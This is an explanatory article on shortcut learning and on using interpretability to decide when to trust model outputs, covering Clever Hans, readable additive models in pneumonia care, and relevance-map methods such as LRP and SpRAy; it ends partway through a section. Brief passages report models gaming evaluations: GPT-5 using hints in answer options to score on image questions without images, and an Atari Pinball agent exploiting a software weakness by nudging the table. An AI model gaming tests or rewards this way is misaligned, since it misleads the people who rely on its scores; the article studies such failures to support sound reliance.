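# Using knowledge of how a model works to decide when to trust its outputs

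## Why a good test score does not show when a model can be trusted

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. It may produce a diagnosis from a chest scan or an answer to a question, and someone then has to decide whether to act on that output. Most people decide based on how often the model was right in a test. Researchers have also found ways to look inside a model and learn what its outputs depend on. This knowledge can also help with the decision, especially when the test results are misleading.

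### How models learn and how people test them

Developers usually collect one set of examples with known answers and split it at random into *training data* and *test data*. The model learns from the training data through a procedure that repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs come close to the known answers. Developers hold back the test data during training and then measure test accuracy, the share of test examples the model gets right. Holding back the test data guards against memorisation, because a model that had only stored the training answers would do badly on new examples.

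A *neural network* is a model made of many simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. The units are arranged in *layers*. The first layer takes the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a scan, each later layer works on the numbers from the layers before it, and the last one produces the output. *Activations* are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations change with each input, so researchers examine the activations for signs of how the network handled a particular case.

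Many models output a score instead of a yes or no, so their accuracy depends on the threshold the user chooses for counting a score as a yes. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that a random case of one kind scores higher than a random case of the other kind, with ties counted as half. For example, it can measure how often a diseased scan scores higher than a healthy one, or a correct answer higher than an incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

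### Clever Hans

In 1904 a Berlin horse called Hans appeared to do arithmetic, read, spell and know the calendar, tapping out his answers with a hoof. Many people suspected his owner, the former mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, of giving him signals. But Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, including the zoologist Schillings, who came as a sceptic and was convinced. That September a commission of thirteen men reported that it had found no tricks and recommended further study.

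The psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran the decisive tests in October and November. As he describes in *Clever Hans* (1911), he asked questions whose answers nobody present knew. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% when the questioner did not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated the sums knowing the totals. Tests with large blinders showed that he relied on sight. He was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

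Pfungst eventually spotted the cue. After asking a question, people leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, their heads involuntarily jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but kept still until 14, and Hans tapped 14.

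The earlier demonstrations were an easy test because every new questioner gave the horse the same cue. They had looked hard because the questioners were new and thousands of spectators were watching for signals. Once Pfungst knew the cue, he also knew which limits to look for. The horse reacted accurately to the head jerk at up to three and a half metres, and never beyond four and a half. Testing only at the usual distance of half a metre or less would not have revealed that limit, however many answers the horse got right.

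### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training and test data but not reliably in use. A *Clever Hans predictor* is a model that gets right answers by using a shortcut. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes one that recognised horses with excellent test accuracy but relied on a source tag in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers put the tag on a picture of a Ferrari, the model's output changed from car to horse.

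*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple network trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left corner, and every moon was in one of the other two. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but guessed at random when the arrangement changed, because it had learned location. It could also have sorted the original pictures by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules do well on test pictures with the same arrangement, so a high score cannot show which one the network learned, no matter how many such pictures are added.

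A shortcut can even improve the score. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes an experiment that added a cough to every recording of emotional speech labeled "happy" and to no others. The area under the curve for detecting "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, even though the model had become worse at its intended job of recognizing happy speech.

Choosing between models by test score can lead developers to pick the worse one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One had learned from the raw posts, where the header word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly always in posts from the atheism group. The other had learned from posts with many of these accidental cues removed. The first classifier scored higher on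 the newsgroup test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on web pages about the same two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that such mistakes happen because the data developers use for selection and testing often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data.

The problem is long-standing and extends beyond pictures. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, list examples from about a dozen fields, including rulers in photographs of skin lesions and the characteristics of particular microphones in speaker identification. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, tested five clinical speech datasets for shortcuts by cutting out the speech. On a dataset for dysarthria, a disorder of muscle control that affects speech, a classifier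 using only the gaps reached an F1 score of 0.90, against 0.82 for the full recordings with the same acoustic features. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) However, that dataset has only fifteen speakers, and pauses and breathing can carry real signs of illness. On one of the two Parkinson's datasets, classifiers using silence from the unprocessed recordings did clearly worse than those using full audio. Still, because a classifier scored 0.90 on the dysarthria dataset without the speech, there is little reason to credit the full-audio score there to the speech.

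Large general-purpose models raise the same doubt. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the accompanying image. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the images and 37.7% without them, where guessing would give 20%. When the researchers removed the images and also replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones, the score dropped to 20%, so the model had been using hints in the list of options. GPT-4o, an older model, mostly declined to answer when the image was missing. This was arguably the most sensible response, but it received the lowest score, 3.4%.

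In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-back questions, it beat every leading image-reading model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A model can therefore pass the test without seeing the images. Models that receive images may still use them, and GPT-5 plainly gained from them in the experiment by Gu and colleagues, but the score alone does not show whether a given model does.

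### A worked example

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 lung scans, half of which show disease. A hospital marker appears on 90% of the diseased scans and 10% of the healthy ones, perhaps because staff use one particular machine for their sickest patients. A model that relies only on the marker would correctly label 450 of the 500 diseased scans and 450 of the 500 healthy ones. Its accuracy would be 90%, the same score another model might get by detecting signs of disease in the lungs.

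Now a new hospital adopts the model. It uses no markers, and 10% of its patients have the disease. The model calls everyone healthy.

| | Test set | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased scans | 500 | 100 |
| Diseased scans found | 450 | 0 |
| Healthy scans | 500 | 900 |
| Healthy scans called healthy | 450 | 900 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Accuracy has not changed, even though the model no longer detects any cases of the disease. The model failed because the marker disappeared, but the disease also became rarer, so labelling every patient healthy was usually correct. If half the new patients had been ill, accuracy would have dropped to 50% and someone would have noticed.

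AUROC does reveal the failure, but only after the new hospital has collected scans with confirmed diagnoses and checked the model against them. In the original test set, a random diseased scan has the marker and a random healthy one lacks it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The two scans tie with probability 0.18, and half of that counts towards AUROC, for a total of 0.90. At the new hospital every pair ties, so AUROC is 0.50. On the original test set, AUROC gives no more sign of the problem than accuracy does.

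The original data did contain a clue, because the model is right on all 900 scans where marker and disease agree and wrong on all 100 where they disagree. But to see this pattern, someone has to suspect the marker and sort the scans by it. Inspecting the model is one way to come to suspect the marker. The example is simple but plausible, since Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise hospitals, for instance by a metal token on the X-ray.

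### Two decisions

People who work with a model face two decisions that call for different evidence. The first is whether to use the model at all, and on which inputs. A hospital making this decision needs to know how the model will behave on the scans it will be given, including kinds that were not in the test set. The second is whether to accept a particular output, such as the model's reading of one patient's scan. An overall accuracy of 90% is little help here, because it applies equally to every scan and gives no reason to double-check one before another. Ribeiro and colleagues make the same distinction between trusting a model and trusting a prediction.

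Deciding whether to adopt a model and deciding whether to trust its diagnosis of a particular scan can require different information. Suppose a model bases its diagnosis on the marker when a scan has one and on the lung tissue when it doesn't. A hospital that doesn't use markers might do well to adopt it. In a hospital that does, a doctor would want to know for each scan whether the diagnosis came from the marker or the lung tissue.

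A *per-input explanation* is an account of what caused one prediction, such as "the marker in the corner of this scan". A *whole-model explanation* is an account of how the model computes its outputs over a stated range of inputs, such as "on scans from this hospital, the model outputs 'disease' whenever there is a marker".

The aim in both decisions is *calibrated reliance*, which means relying on a model where it is reliable and not elsewhere. The idea is older than current AI. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and ask how well trust matches what a machine can do. Their examples include both too much reliance and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic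 controllers and lost the benefit of them.

Researchers now use advice experiments to measure how well people decide when to trust an AI. A person answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and may then change their own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two rates: how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Ideally both equal 1. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that how often people agree with the AI is a poor measure, because agreement includes accepting bad advice. But even the two better rates rely on hindsight. Someone who accepts an answer of a kind that is right 99 times in 100 has made a sound decision, yet it counts against them if that answer turns out to be wrong. When deciding, a person can only have evidence about how reliable the model is on similar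 cases.

Lee and See distinguish several grounds for trusting a machine, including its performance (its record) and its process (how it works). Test scores are evidence of performance, while knowledge of a model's *mechanism*, the internal computation that turns input into output, is evidence of process. It is an open question whether people can use such knowledge to decide when to rely on a model, and whether it works better than evidence that is easier to get. The easier evidence can be effective. For example, a trial on scans from a second hospital would have exposed the marker without anyone looking inside the model.

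People can use knowledge of how a model works to judge a model they keep running, accepting some outputs and checking or refusing others. They can instead learn what the model has learned and act on that themselves without deploying it, a proposal called microscope AI. If a network had learned to detect a real sign of disease that no radiologist knew about, a hospital could keep using the network or teach its radiologists the sign.

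## Reading every rule of a model built to be readable

A model is easiest to inspect when a person can directly read every rule it has learned. Such *readable models* include short lists of if-then rules and the points systems that doctors use to score risk. For tables of data such as patient records, a more flexible option is the *generalized additive model with pairwise interactions* (GA2M). The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) is a common version.

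### A sum of curves

A GA2M has a curve for each input feature, such as age or blood pressure, and a surface for some pairs of features. To make a prediction, it reads one value off each curve and surface and adds them up. When the outcome is yes or no, the formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where p is the predicted probability of a yes, β₀ is a constant, xᵢ is the value of feature i, fᵢ is that feature's curve, and fᵢⱼ is the surface for features i and j. The left side is the *log-odds*. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by about 2.7.

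*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) explains how an EBM learns its curves. The EBM starts by making the same prediction for every case, based on how common the outcome is in the training data. It then fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, using only one feature, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the model. It repeats this for each feature in turn, often for thousands of rounds. Since each tree uses a single feature, the trees for each feature add up to one stepped curve. It then looks for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining error and fits surfaces for the best pairs. Finally, it shifts every curve and surface so that its average over the training data is zero.

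The curves are a faithful explanation because the model computes its predictions from them. In the pneumonia model described below, being under 50 subtracts 0.27 from the log-odds of death and being 86 adds 0.35. If we ignore the surfaces that involve age, the older patient's odds are about 1.9 times as high. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which applies EBMs to genetic sequences, recommends finding where a curve changes and checking how many training examples support each change.

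### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight.

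The project also tried a less accurate system that learned if-then rules. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their risk fell below that of other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) points out that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

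The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as dropping the asthma feature or retraining without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but a researcher could correct it by changing one number.

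In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted an additive model to pneumonia data from the same source, in which a history of asthma lowers the predicted odds of death by 20%. Suppose a hospital used this model to admit pneumonia patients whose predicted risk of death is at least 10%. It would admit a patient without asthma whose predicted risk is 11%, or odds of 0.11 / 0.89 = 0.124. For an otherwise identical patient with asthma, the model multiplies the odds by 0.8, giving 0.099, or a risk of 9%. The hospital would send this patient home without the care that had made asthma appear to lower the risk of death.

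Several such rules can combine. Lengerich and colleagues found that a history of chest pain reduced the odds by more than 30% and chronic lung disease by 18%. A patient with all three conditions would have less than half the odds of an otherwise identical patient with none (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.82 = 0.46). Counting these conditions would move someone with a predicted risk of 19% below the hospital's threshold.

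Asthma is therefore an unusual shortcut, because the cue stops working when the hospital acts on it. Testing the model on held-back patients from the same data cannot reveal the problem, since those with asthma received the extra care too.

### The readable model's results

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352, using 46 features. They also predicted which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of going home, training on 195,901 patients and testing on 100,823.

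| Model | AUROC, pneumonia | AUROC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees, which makes them hard to read. The GA2M beat both on pneumonia and practically tied with LogitBoost on readmission. It also came close to the 1990s neural network, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data.

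The pneumonia model consisted of 46 curves and 10 surfaces. The researchers found the asthma rule again, and they also found rules for chest pain and chronic lung disease that the original project had missed. In an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana wrote that the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain rule too. Nobody had known, because the rule-learning system had not produced a rule for it. The decision to distrust the network looks sound in hindsight.

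The curves also revealed problems with the data. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, meaning that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No recorded rates fell between 40 and 120, so the curve in that range was not based on any data.

The readmission model had 3,956 features and more than 4,000 curves and surfaces, too many to read in full, so the researchers instead sorted the contributions for individual patients. For one patient with a 93% predicted risk, the largest contributions came from 40 hospital stays in total, including 19 in the past year. Sorting the contributions explains one prediction exactly, but it would not reveal a bad rule that affects other patients.

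### Finding and editing suspect rules

A developer can remove the asthma rule by setting its curve to zero. Because every curve averages zero, this does not bias the overall predictions up or down. An expert who believes asthma raises the risk can instead redraw the curve to match.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, an editing tool built for this purpose. A user can select part of a curve and flatten it, draw a straight line across it, or force it to keep rising or falling. The tool immediately recalculates accuracy, shows which kinds of patients the edit affects, and keeps a history so users can undo changes.

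The team used it with a physician to edit the pneumonia model. They removed the asthma effect and smoothed a sudden rise in risk at age 87. They also raised the risk for patients over 100, whom the model had rated about as safe as patients 30 years younger. That last edit affected 28 patients in the sample, disproportionately women, and lowered accuracy by 0.0004, so a developer who judged edits by accuracy alone would have rejected it.

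Lengerich and colleagues automated part of the search for suspect rules. Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement crosses a round number, and this can distort the curves. They searched the curves for sudden jumps, and for peaks where the risk starts to fall even though the patient's condition is getting worse. They tested each possible jump by replacing it with a straight line and checking how much worse the model then fitted the data. They ignored valleys, because a valley usually marks the healthy range.

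In three decades of intensive-care records from one hospital, the risk of death rose with blood sodium but fell above 150 milliequivalents per litre. Patients above 155 had a lower predicted risk than patients at 145, whose sodium was much closer to normal. Treatment records showed that doctors gave more water and electrolytes at the higher levels, which supports the view that treatment caused the drop. Lengerich and colleagues say confirming this would take studies that follow new patients.

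### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere could replace it. One that agrees 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user may not know which. Even an explanation that predicts the model's outputs well can name the wrong features. For instance, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal record, while an explanation reproduces its outputs using race, because race correlates with both in the data.

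Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. On tables of meaningful features, different methods often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, but interpretable results helped the team correct the data and improve accuracy considerably. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest, needs more than 130 inputs. On data from one Florida county, a list of three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences did about as well. Using fewer inputs also reduces clerical errors. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake.

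Many different models often fit a limited dataset almost equally well. Rudin calls this collection the *Rashomon set*, and the larger it is, the more likely it is to contain a readable model about as accurate as the rest. Rudin therefore suggests banning unreadable models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker proposal would require companies to report how well readable methods perform on the same task. Rudin concedes that readable models can take more expertise and computing to build, and that companies may struggle to profit from a model that anyone can copy.

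Critics doubt that additive models are as accurate as more complex ones. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a review of the field, describes them as performing worse. Wang (2025), in *Multiplicative-Additive Constrained Models*, attributes this to their leaving out interactions among three or more features. The evidence is mixed. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared methods on ten datasets. An EBM without pairwise terms averaged an AUROC of 0.866, the same as boosted trees that could combine features. But on one set of intensive-care records it scored 0.834, against 0.860 for a random forest. Hsiao and colleagues found a similar gap when predicting where an earthquake would make the ground spread sideways. The EBM scored 0.88 and boosted trees scored 0.92.

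Rudin denies only that a trade-off is inevitable, so these gaps do not refute her. But they mean developers need to measure the difference on each task. Where the readable model is worse, someone has to weigh its extra errors against the faults that might go unnoticed in the other model.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

The Rashomon set is a problem for readable models too, because it may contain several that disagree. Chang and colleagues trained two kinds of EBM on records of 6,172 Florida defendants. The standard version, which cycles through all the features, showed a clear effect of race on predicted rearrest. The other, which picked the most useful feature at each step, showed almost none. Their AUROCs were 0.743 and 0.745. The second model may still reflect racial differences through other features that correlate with race, so its nearly flat curve for race is poor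 evidence that it is fair.

Correlated features cause this ambiguity. If two features always have the same value, a model can put the whole effect on the first curve, put it all on the second, or make the first too steep and cancel the excess with the second, all without changing its predictions on the training data. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the general case, in which adding a pattern to one term and subtracting a matching pattern from another leaves the training error unchanged. Developers can add a penalty that discourages such redundancy, as *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) discusses, but this only selects one version and cannot establish which feature matters in the world. The choice of version affects predictions once the features stop varying together, for instance at a hospital that orders different tests.

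The fitting method can also create details that aren't real. Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, and the EBM still learned a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. They had taken similar features at those values in the real data as signs of treatment thresholds. So a jump at a round number is a reason to investigate. The sodium finding is stronger because treatment records support it.

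### When a strange rule is right

An expert can also delete a rule that should have stayed. Whether a rule is right depends partly on the decision the model is used for. Caruana (2022) notes that the unedited pneumonia model suits health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under existing care. The same model needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

Experts can disagree even when the purpose is clear. Wang and colleagues showed seven data scientists a loan model in which applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with a little. Five found this plausible, reasoning that people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five removed the pattern anyway, one because the company did "not want a model to punish people with no debt". Another said finance experts should decide. Such edits reflect a policy as well as a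 belief about the facts.

The earthquake study by Hsiao and colleagues shows how hard it can be to judge a rule. Their EBM had learned that groundwater less than 0.7 metres deep made sideways spreading less likely, which contradicts the physics. Only 21 training sites had such shallow water, and the ground had spread at just two of them. The researchers suspected that a missing feature, such as soil type, explained the pattern. They edited this and other rules to fit the physics, which lowered accuracy by 4–5%. If the missing feature really is soil type, the old rule may have improved predictions around Christchurch, where the data came from, but made them worse elsewhere. Data from another earthquake would help test this.

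Instead of deleting a rule, one can supply the missing information. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a variable that accounts for the asthma effect and retraining, after which asthma would probably raise the predicted risk. Even this might not be enough for the pneumonia decision. According to Lengerich and colleagues, the data covered only hospital inpatients, so they contain no direct evidence of what happens to similar patients sent home. Caruana (2017) adds that collecting the right data for asthma would be unethical. Reading the model can reveal this gap, but anyone who edits a curve to fill it has to rely on expert judgement.

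### Images and text

Readable rules require features that mean something to a person, so a curve for the brightness of one pixel would be useless. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) used an EBM to find overshooting tops, which are domes of cloud that rise above severe storms, in satellite images. The researchers first had to reduce the images to three measurements at each location: brightness, temperature and the texture of cold clouds. The resulting model is readable but can use only what they thought to measure. Wang and colleagues treated text similarly in a model of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Most of its features recorded whether a particular word, such as "fever", appeared in the description of a child's symptoms.

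For images, Rudin proposes neural networks that compare parts of a picture with examples learned in training. To identify a sparrow, such a network might match the bird's head and throat to those of known sparrows and add up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. A person can see which parts matched, but the network learns its own measure of similarity, so the reason for a match may still be unclear. Most image and language models don't show even these matches, and researchers have to find the models' shortcuts without a list of rules to read.

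## Finding shortcuts by sorting relevance maps

Researchers can estimate how much each pixel contributed to a particular output of an image model. These scores form a *relevance map*, usually shown as a coloured overlay on the picture. Each map covers only one prediction, so to learn how a model behaves across a whole dataset, researchers can compute thousands of maps and sort them into groups that look alike. If all the maps in a group highlight the same corner of the picture, the model may be using a shortcut there.

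### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) produces such a map in two passes. In the forward pass, the network processes the picture as usual and outputs a score for a class, such as "horse". The backward pass divides that score among the units in the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and so on down to the pixels. The basic rule is

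Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to it (the activation of i times the weight of the connection). The sum over k covers all the inputs of unit j. A unit that feeds several others adds up the shares it gets from each.

Suppose a unit has two inputs, with activations 2 and 1 and weights 3 and 2. They contribute 6 and 2, for a total of 8. If the unit has a relevance of 4, the first input gets 6/8 of it, which is 3, and the second gets 2/8, which is 1. Since the shares always add up to the unit's relevance, the relevances of all the pixels add up to the network's score for the class. We can therefore add up the relevance inside any region, such as a corner of the picture, and compare it with the rest.

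Contributions can also be negative. If the second input contributes −5.9 instead of 2, the total is only 0.1, and the same rule gives the inputs relevances of 240 and −236. The relevances still add up to 4, but they are useless as an explanation. Researchers therefore use variants of the rule. One variant adds a small number to the divisor, which keeps the shares moderate but loses a little relevance. Another counts only positive contributions, so the first input would get all 4.

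The choice of rule affects the map. For part of one model, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rule that splits a unit's relevance equally among its inputs. The relevances still add up to the output under this rule, even though it ignores what each input contributed. Meeting that condition therefore doesn't prove that a map is faithful, and separate tests are needed to check whether it is.

### Spectral relevance analysis

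Going through maps one by one is slow, and a person can easily miss a pattern that appears in only a few of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy) to do the sorting. It has six steps:

1. Compute a relevance map for every picture of one class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. The researchers used a grid of 20 by 20 cells and got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
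3. Build a similarity graph by linking each map to the few maps most like it.
4. Calculate the graph's eigenvalues, which indicate how many separate groups it contains.
5. Assign each map to a group with a standard clustering algorithm.
6. Have a person look at the pictures and maps in each group and work out what they have in common.

The eigenvalues in step 4 come from a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. W lists the strength of the link between every two maps, and D has each map's total link strength on its diagonal. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. For example, if four maps have one link of strength 1 between the first two and another between the last two, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the second map to the third, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and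 2.1. Only one is exactly zero, but the large jump after the second, called an *eigengap*, still points to two groups. Groups in real data nearly always have some links between them, so researchers look for eigengaps instead of counting zeros.

### Horses and aeroplanes

The horse classifier that relied on a source tag was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small visual patterns in each region of a picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with a neural network on the same benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The two were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 80.5% and 81.6%. (Average precision is high when a model ranks the pictures with horses above the rest.)

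In the relevance maps, the network's relevance fell on horses and riders, while much of the Fisher vector classifier's fell on the tag. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and the network's output hardly changed. This test and the one with the tagged Ferrari are stronger evidence than the maps, because they show that the tag could change the classifier's answer.

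SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four groups, which the researchers interpreted as four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting the tag in upright pictures
- detecting the tag in wide pictures
- detecting hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding competitions

The same analysis found only one connected group in the original pictures, and only one in the network's maps. The four groups therefore reflected how this model used the pictures, and someone sorting the pictures by appearance would probably not have found them.

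The researchers knew about the tag before they developed SpRAy, so finding it again was a fairly easy test. The aeroplane class was a harder test because they had looked through the network's maps for all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong. SpRAy found a small group of aeroplane maps with high relevance along the top and bottom borders. The network needed square inputs, so the developers had filled the space above and below wide photographs by repeating the edge pixels, which usually produced plain blue strips in the aeroplane images.

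They then filled the space in other ways. On aeroplane pictures, random noise lowered the network's aeroplane score the most, while sky-blue strips lowered it only slightly. Sky-blue strips raised the score on pictures without aeroplanes. The strips mattered more at the top and bottom than at the sides, as you would expect if the network had learned what photographs of the sky look like. However, most of the relevance for this class was still on the aeroplanes. The network could recognise aeroplanes, but a user would have reason to double-check its detections in pictures of empty sky.

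### Pinball and Breakout

Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied networks that had learned to play Atari video games better than people. In Pinball, the relevance maps showed that the network ignored the flippers. It steered the ball entirely by nudging the table. It sent the ball past one target exactly four times to earn an extra ball, then moved it to another target where it could keep scoring. Its high score depended on a weakness in the software. A real pinball machine ends the ball after a few strong nudges, and an update to the game could do the same.

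The maps for Breakout showed a strategy that people also use. The player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and can score quickly by digging a tunnel through the wall so the ball gets above it. In maps of six networks at 200 stages of training, relevance rose first on the ball, then on the paddle, and after about 40 stages on the tunnel. An older method, sensitivity analysis, measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Its maps highlighted the area around the ball but never the tunnel, so they would not have shown the change in strategy.

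The network had a sensible strategy but was still unreliable in some situations. Late in one game, it missed the ball, kept pushing the paddle against the right-hand wall and never launched a new ball. The researchers suggested that it had seen too few nearly cleared screens in training. The problem was hard to notice during normal play because the program made a random move 10% of the time, which would eventually launch the ball.

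### Searching a thousand classes

A person can compare the eigenvalues of 20 classes, but the ImageNet benchmark has 1,000. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) automated this step with a separability score. The score is high when the groups of maps within a class are far apart compared with the spread inside each group. Researchers can inspect the highest-scoring classes first.

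Sorting the maps revealed several likely shortcuts in a standard image network. Maps for "garbage truck" highlighted a watermark, and maps for "stole" (a kind of shawl) highlighted the heads of shop mannequins. Many "laptop" pictures showed the same computer-drawn lid with different designs printed on it.

To check the score, the researchers looked for shortcuts by hand in the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the highest-scoring classes, the score predicted well which ones had shortcuts. In the other two sets it did little better than chance, and some of the lowest-scoring classes contained shortcuts. High scores are therefore useful for choosing which classes to inspect, but a low score is a poor reason to trust the model on a class.

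The researchers also planted shortcuts of their own, so that they knew which ones SpRAy should find. They trained ten networks on handwritten digits, each time colouring a fifth of the examples of one digit. They then coloured every test digit to see whether each network relied on the colour. SpRAy detected most of the shortcuts but missed some. For example, the network trained with coloured 8s often misclassified other coloured digits as 8s, yet its separability score was close to zero.

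A high score can also have a harmless cause. In the class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups contained ordinary pictures of them. Only the third of the 32 groups showed a probable shortcut, with relevance on men's bare chests. Anders and colleagues concluded that a person still has to make the final decision.

They tried two ways of correcting the network. One adds the misleading cue to training pictures from every class and continues training, so that the cue no longer predicts any one class. The other finds a direction in the network's activations that represents the cue and gives every picture the same value along it, without retraining. The first method clearly helped with Chinese characters printed across pictures of cartons. It made little difference for the garbage truck watermark because that cue, despite its high relevance in some pictures, had hardly lowered the uncorrected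 network's accuracy when added to every test picture.

The second method can remove too much. Some pictures of stoles had rounded corners, and all of these pictures showed the same person wearing the same blue stole. When the researchers applied the correction deep in the network, it mainly reduced the relevance of the stole. With only these examples, the method could not separate the corners from the stole, which the network was supposed to recognise.

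### Models trained without labels

Many developers now start from a model that someone else trained on a large collection of unlabelled pictures. This model turns each picture into a list of numbers, called the picture's *representation*, and developers train a small classifier on these numbers for their own task. A shortcut in the representation can affect every classifier built on it.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested this with PubMedCLIP, a model that learned from medical images paired with captions. They used its representations to train a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The X-rays came from a large hospital collection from before the pandemic and a smaller, more varied GitHub collection that included all the COVID-19 cases.

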